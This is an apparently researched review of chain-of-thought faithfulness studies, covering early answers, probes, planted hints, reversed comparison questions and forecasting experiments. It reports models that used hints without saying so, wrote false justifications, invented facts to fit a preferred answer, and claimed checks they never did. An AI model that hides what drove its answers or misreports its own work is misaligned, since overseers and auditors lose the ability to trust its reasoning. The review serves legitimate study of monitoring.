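A simple model can accommodate both kinds of response. It is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that language models work this way. Suppose a model begins with a leaning p towards one of two answers, and each part of the reasoning adds evidence for or against it. Evidence adds up conveniently in log-odds:

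L = ln(p / (1 − p))

final L = starting L + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

A leaning of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. If the reasoning adds evidence of −3, the total is −0.8, or a probability of 0.31, so the model is now more likely to give the other answer. The table shows the effect on other leanings.

| Starting leaning | Starting log-odds | After evidence of −1 | After evidence of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
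| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

In this model, deleting the reasoning leaves the initial leaning in place, so few answers change. Misleading text adds evidence against that leaning and can reverse it even when it is strong. If the language model's own reasoning usually agrees with its initial leaning, that reasoning makes the leading answer more probable, as in the forecasts.

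However, the evidence may depend on the leaning. A model that leans towards "yes" may mostly write arguments for "yes" and then treat them as new support. Its confidence would grow without its accuracy improving, which would fit the small gain on the forecasts.

An experiment by Okcu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much one sentence can affect a model's choice. Partway through GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning, they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice of move was correct, then forced it to choose. The results depended on how strongly the model had favoured the move it would eventually have made.

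| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Switched to the suggested move (%) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90 |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5 |

A probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of 2.9, so the sentence must often have lowered the log-odds by 3 or more. A supporting sentence raised the average probability of the leading move from 0.757 to 0.989, an increase of about 3.4 in log-odds. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. But the model had to choose immediately after the added sentence, and it might have rejected the suggestion if it had been able to continue reasoning.

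On Anachronisms, misleading text changed most of the answers that looked settled before the reasoning started. This counts against the alternative view that every question is either settled by then, so that nothing the model writes will change the answer, or open, with no useful leaning in the early activations. A weaker form of this view is still possible, in which the model's own reasoning never overturns a settled answer.

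Scalena and colleagues found abrupt jumps in confidence, but a steady rise in log-odds can also produce them. For example, log-odds that rise from −9 to 9 in steps of 6 give probabilities of 0.0001, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.9999, which look like a single jump. Plotting confidence as log-odds would show whether the sentences before and after the jump also contributed.

Running each question many times would be more informative. Suppose a well-calibrated probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for each question in a group. If the model leans moderately toward "yes" on all of them and the evidence varies from run to run, each question should end in "yes" in roughly 70% of its runs. If the group is a mixture of settled and open questions, about 40% should end in "yes" every time and the other 60% only half the time, which also averages 70%. If some questions always end in "yes" and the rest never do,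 that would suggest that the model reliably finds something while reasoning that the probe couldn't read.

Cox and colleagues recorded only one run per question for their probes, which makes all three patterns look the same. With twenty runs per question, a share of 70% would have a standard error of about 10 points, small enough to tell most of these questions apart. A researcher could then insert contrary passages of increasing strength into the reasoning. If the model weighs evidence against a leaning, stronger leanings should take stronger passages to reverse. Any answers that are settled should survive even the strongest passage.

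## When an early answer makes the written reasoning a rationalization

Reasoning that follows an early answer can still give the true grounds for it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning their measure classes as post-hoc can be faithful, and that reasoning which isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) makes a similar point about easy questions in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. For these questions, one pass over the prompt may determine both the written reasoning and the final answer. Editing the reasoning would then not change the answer, even though the reasoning gives the real grounds for it.

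Evidence of rationalization therefore has to address whether the stated reasons include what influenced the answer, and whether changing those reasons would change the answer.

### Grounds, checks and inventions

Suppose a model has an early "yes" to the question about Mbappé going in studs up. The model may then write down the facts it already used, that Mbappé plays soccer and that going in studs up is a soccer action. It may instead go through those facts again to check the "yes". Or the "yes" may have come from something else, such as a user's remark that the sentence sounds fine, and the model may write about soccer to support it.

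The text could be identical in all three cases, but the answers should respond differently to changes in the prompt.

| What the model does | Change a cited fact in the question | Remove a cue that the text omits | Start from a wrong early answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its true grounds | Answer changes | Answer stays | Answer stays wrong |
| Checks the early answer | Answer changes | Answer stays | Model sometimes corrects it |
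| Invents support | Answer stays | Answer changes | Answer stays wrong |

Replacing Mbappé with a basketball player changes a cited fact, so a model that relies on the athlete's sport should then answer "no". On a close question, the cited facts and a user's remark may both affect the answer, and changing either one would then change it.

It is better to change the fact in the question than in the model's reasoning, because a capable model may rightly contradict a faulty argument that a researcher inserts.

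Removing the cue is the most direct way to test whether a model invented support for its answer, but the researcher has to know what the cue is. The simplest way to know is to plant one, as Turpin and colleagues did in 2023.

### Planted hints

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combined planted hints with probes. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint favouring that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt marking the correct choice. Mirtaheri and Belkin sorted the answers as follows, using a hint for option B as an example.

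| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

The models rarely switched to an option that the hint had not named, so the motivated answers probably came from the hint and not just from the altered prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted to study only responses that didn't acknowledge the hint, so they dropped those whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't filter the responses to the earlier-reply hints, so some of those may acknowledge the hint.

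The probes applied just before the reasoning separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned cases, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning clearly beat GPT-5-nano for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and slightly beat it for Llama-3.1-8B.

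The early result doesn't show that the models had already settled on the hinted option. Whether a case is motivated or aligned depends on whether the hint matches the answer the model would otherwise give. A linear probe can't make such a comparison, for the same reason that it can't match an athlete's sport to an action. Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly used a non-linear probe, which compares a new state x with each training state x′:

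K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L)

Training states close to x count most towards the prediction. The probe learns the matrix M, which gives more weight to the directions that matter for the label, while L sets how quickly a training state's influence fades with distance. Such a probe could itself compare the hint with the model's own leaning. Its advantage over linear probes was clearest before the reasoning, as one would expect if the state held the hint and the leaning separately.

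If the models usually answer correctly without a hint, most aligned hints point to the right option and most motivated ones to a wrong option. A probe or GPT-5-nano could then do well just by recognizing wrong options.

Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen3-8B on general exam questions with an expert's hint, their accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance (0.25) in the middle, and returned to 0.95 by the end. The predictions at the end were also accurate when the model had rejected the hint, so the probes weren't just detecting the letter the model was about to write. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. If so, some hints may take effect late in the reasoning rather than through an early answer.

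### How often models mention the hint

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often two reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that offered an answer obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't evidence that the model disclosed what it used.

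Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also disclose more in it. The disclosure rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers on over 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer.

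These questions were easy enough that the models didn't need a chain of thought. Anthropic acknowledges that on harder tasks a model might have to write down its real reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. The models also acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency less often (35.5%) than hints that relied on deference to someone else's opinion (53.9%).

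A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answers. Young concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. But answers usually leave out most of the thinking, and a keyword search can't distinguish a model that credits a hint from one that dismisses it. Classification is hard even with better tools. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

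*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that all these tests mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over many layers and tokens. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that were unfaithful by the hint test were faithful by other measures. With larger inference budgets, the hint also appeared in the chain of thought much more often.

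The objection is correct that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the stated reasons had no effect. But the omission is more serious than leaving out a minor detail. Without the hint, the model had the same question and the same knowledge but chose another option, so the reasons it gives for B weren't enough on their own. A reader who takes them as the explanation will wrongly expect the model to choose B without the hint too.

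### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planting a cue. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the order. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes in 25 of 25 runs when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and yes in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it put the other film before or after that year to fit its answer. The responses printed in the paper date *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990 for the first question and 2013 for the second.

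The main experiment used 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. A larger budget slightly raised Claude's rate. It sometimes made up grounds for an answer, where with the short budget it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information.

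A contradiction shows that at least one of the explanations is flawed, but not why. The order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls, in which case the explanation would be faithful but based on wrong facts. This could account for many of the pairs, since in the median model, the facts changed but the argument did not in 52% of them.

It can't explain the 18% in which the model kept its facts and changed only its argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly placed the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often argued that "south of" has no meaning between continents, and incorrectly answered no again.

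Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for the bias before the reasoning. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to predict how often a type of question gets a "yes", and tested them on subjects left out of the training. A probe at a colon in the prompt explained about two-thirds of the variation. This was the best result across many layers and positions, and they report no text-only baseline, so words such as "later" and "earlier" may account for some of it. The probe also predicts an average tendency, not the answer to any one question. The result supports the idea of an early bias, but only steering could show that this bias produces the contradictions.

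### Removing the evidence behind a forecast

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a forecasting model's reasoning reflects the news articles that influence its forecasts. They removed one article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions and compared the model's stated probability and its reasoning with the originals, averaging over three runs. In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between runs on the same prompt.

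The threshold of 0.05 is low. If the stated probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.066, about 35% of the comparisons would exceed the threshold by chance, which is the share that Sarfati and colleagues observed. The missing article may therefore have had no influence in some of the 107 cases. The measure of change in the reasoning is also crude. It counts shared words and matching sequences of characters, so it could miss a one-word change that reverses how the model weighs a fact.

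A probe trained to predict whether the forecast would be correct moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107 cases. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector. It seems to detect shifts that the text doesn't show, but its agreement with the stated probability can't establish that the missing article caused the shift.

Adding evidence gave a very different result. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted its claims and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions. It adopted the claims without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. The results may differ partly because real articles overlap. If two articles report the same poll, removing one makes the forecast less certain but doesn't change the argument. The unchanged reasoning would then be true, and its only flaw would be that it doesn't show how much evidence supported it.

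### How the researchers interpret post-hoc reasoning

Cox and colleagues regard post-hoc reasoning as an efficient strategy when the early answer is right. When the early answer is wrong, they expect the failures they saw under steering, such as false premises that support the answer. This is a sensible view of accuracy, but the written reasoning can be untrue even when the answer is correct. Arcuschin and colleagues give the example of a maths competition problem that asks for every n such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, and then reported that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, but the response contains no such examination.

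Boppana and colleagues explain performative reasoning with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant and clear, and say no more than necessary. Training that rewards correct answers tends to favour truth and relevance, but it does little to encourage a model to be brief or to announce early that it has an answer. This fits DeepSeek-R1's long recitals of exam options. Boppana and colleagues concede that Grice's account explains rationalization less well, because giving a false reason breaks the rule of truthfulness, which training should favour.

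Kudo and colleagues find the reasoning faithful on multi-step arithmetic. This is compatible with the other findings because these tasks have almost no early answer to rationalize. nostalgebraist accepts that models leave things out but objects to the general distrust this has caused, since people also omit many influences when they explain their decisions, and readers still learn from those explanations. nostalgebraist does expect misleading reasoning when training penalizes a model for revealing its real reasons.

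The most useful evidence on this disagreement comes from comparing strong early answers with weak ones. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with a strong initial belief mostly give the same answer with and without reasoning, and that unfaithful reasoning is more likely when that belief is weak. The hint experiments fit this pattern. Anthropic's models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, and the models that Mirtaheri and Belkin tested followed hints more on common-sense questions than on algebra. A model with a strong initial belief has less need to invent reasons, but when a model only slightly favors an answer, a cue that it never mentions can change the answer. A high probe score at the colon could therefore indicate that rationalization is less likely, at least when no cue in the prompt produced the early answer.

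### When the early and final answers agree

If the model gives the answer it had at the start, the reader eventually learns that answer, but the text may leave out how confident the model was. In DeepSeek-R1's response about the "New World Order", the probe was confident from the start, so even if every stated fact were true, the reader would still get the wrong impression of how open the question was.

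The opposite error is more dangerous. Claude didn't know when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. When asked only for the date, without extended thinking, it said it had no specific information. In the comparisons, Claude acknowledged doubt about the dates in about a third of its thinking texts but in none of its final responses.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't fully solve this. Sarfati and colleagues studied a forecasting model that was right 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. A probe on the model's activations ranked the forecasts no better than the stated numbers did, but it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.093 to 0.044.

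### Reading the reasoning to audit a model

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps reveal flaws in a model's reasoning, which is grounds to discount the result, but can't certify that a result is sound. An auditor can see an invented date or a missing proof in the text, but not a hint that the model never mentions.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, finds that the reasoning may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it omits something relevant. An auditor who has to establish why a model rejected a job applicant needs a full account of what influenced the decision, but a monitor can look for a plan to disable a safeguard without one.

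That auditor should test the suspected cause directly. To find out whether the applicant's university affected the decision, the auditor can change only the university and run both versions many times. With 20 runs of each, the difference between the two rejection rates has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so detecting a small effect would take far more runs. If the university matters, the auditor should check whether the model mentions it in its thinking as well as in its answer, since the thinking is more likely to include it.

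Probes could help choose which responses to examine, but a probe's flag is weak evidence. Suppose 5% of responses follow a hidden cue, and a probe has an AUC of 0.80, near the top of the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin found for probes applied before the reasoning. If the scores for responses that follow the cue and those that don't form bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches 70% of the first group also flags about 25% of the second. Among 1,000 responses, the probe would flag 35 that followed the cue and about 240 that didn't, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

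### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

The claims in the table assume that the experiment included suitable controls and that the effect was larger than the variation between runs.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it allows |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts the final answer from the pre-reasoning state | The final answer is predictable before the reasoning |
| The probe also beats a text baseline, on questions where it can't do the work itself | The model has probably computed an early answer, or a concept close to it |
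| A forced answer matches the final answer | The model can reach this answer without its written reasoning |
| Steering at every token after the prompt flips the answer | The direction can influence the answer at some point |
| An edit to the pre-reasoning state alone flips the answer | The early answer influences the final one |
| Misleading text in place of the reasoning flips the answer | The written reasoning can override any early answer |
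| A hint changes the answer and the reasoning omits it | The reasoning leaves out something that made the difference, whenever it took effect |
| A model gives the same answer to opposite questions, with different arguments from the same facts | At least one of the explanations is unreliable, and the cause is probably a bias |
| Removing an article moves the forecast but not the reasoning | The reasoning doesn't show how much the forecast depended on that article |
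| A cue the reasoning omits changes the answer, and changing the facts it cites does not | The reasoning is a rationalization |
| The same result, and an edit that removes the cue's effect from the pre-reasoning state restores the original answer | The reasoning rationalizes an early answer |
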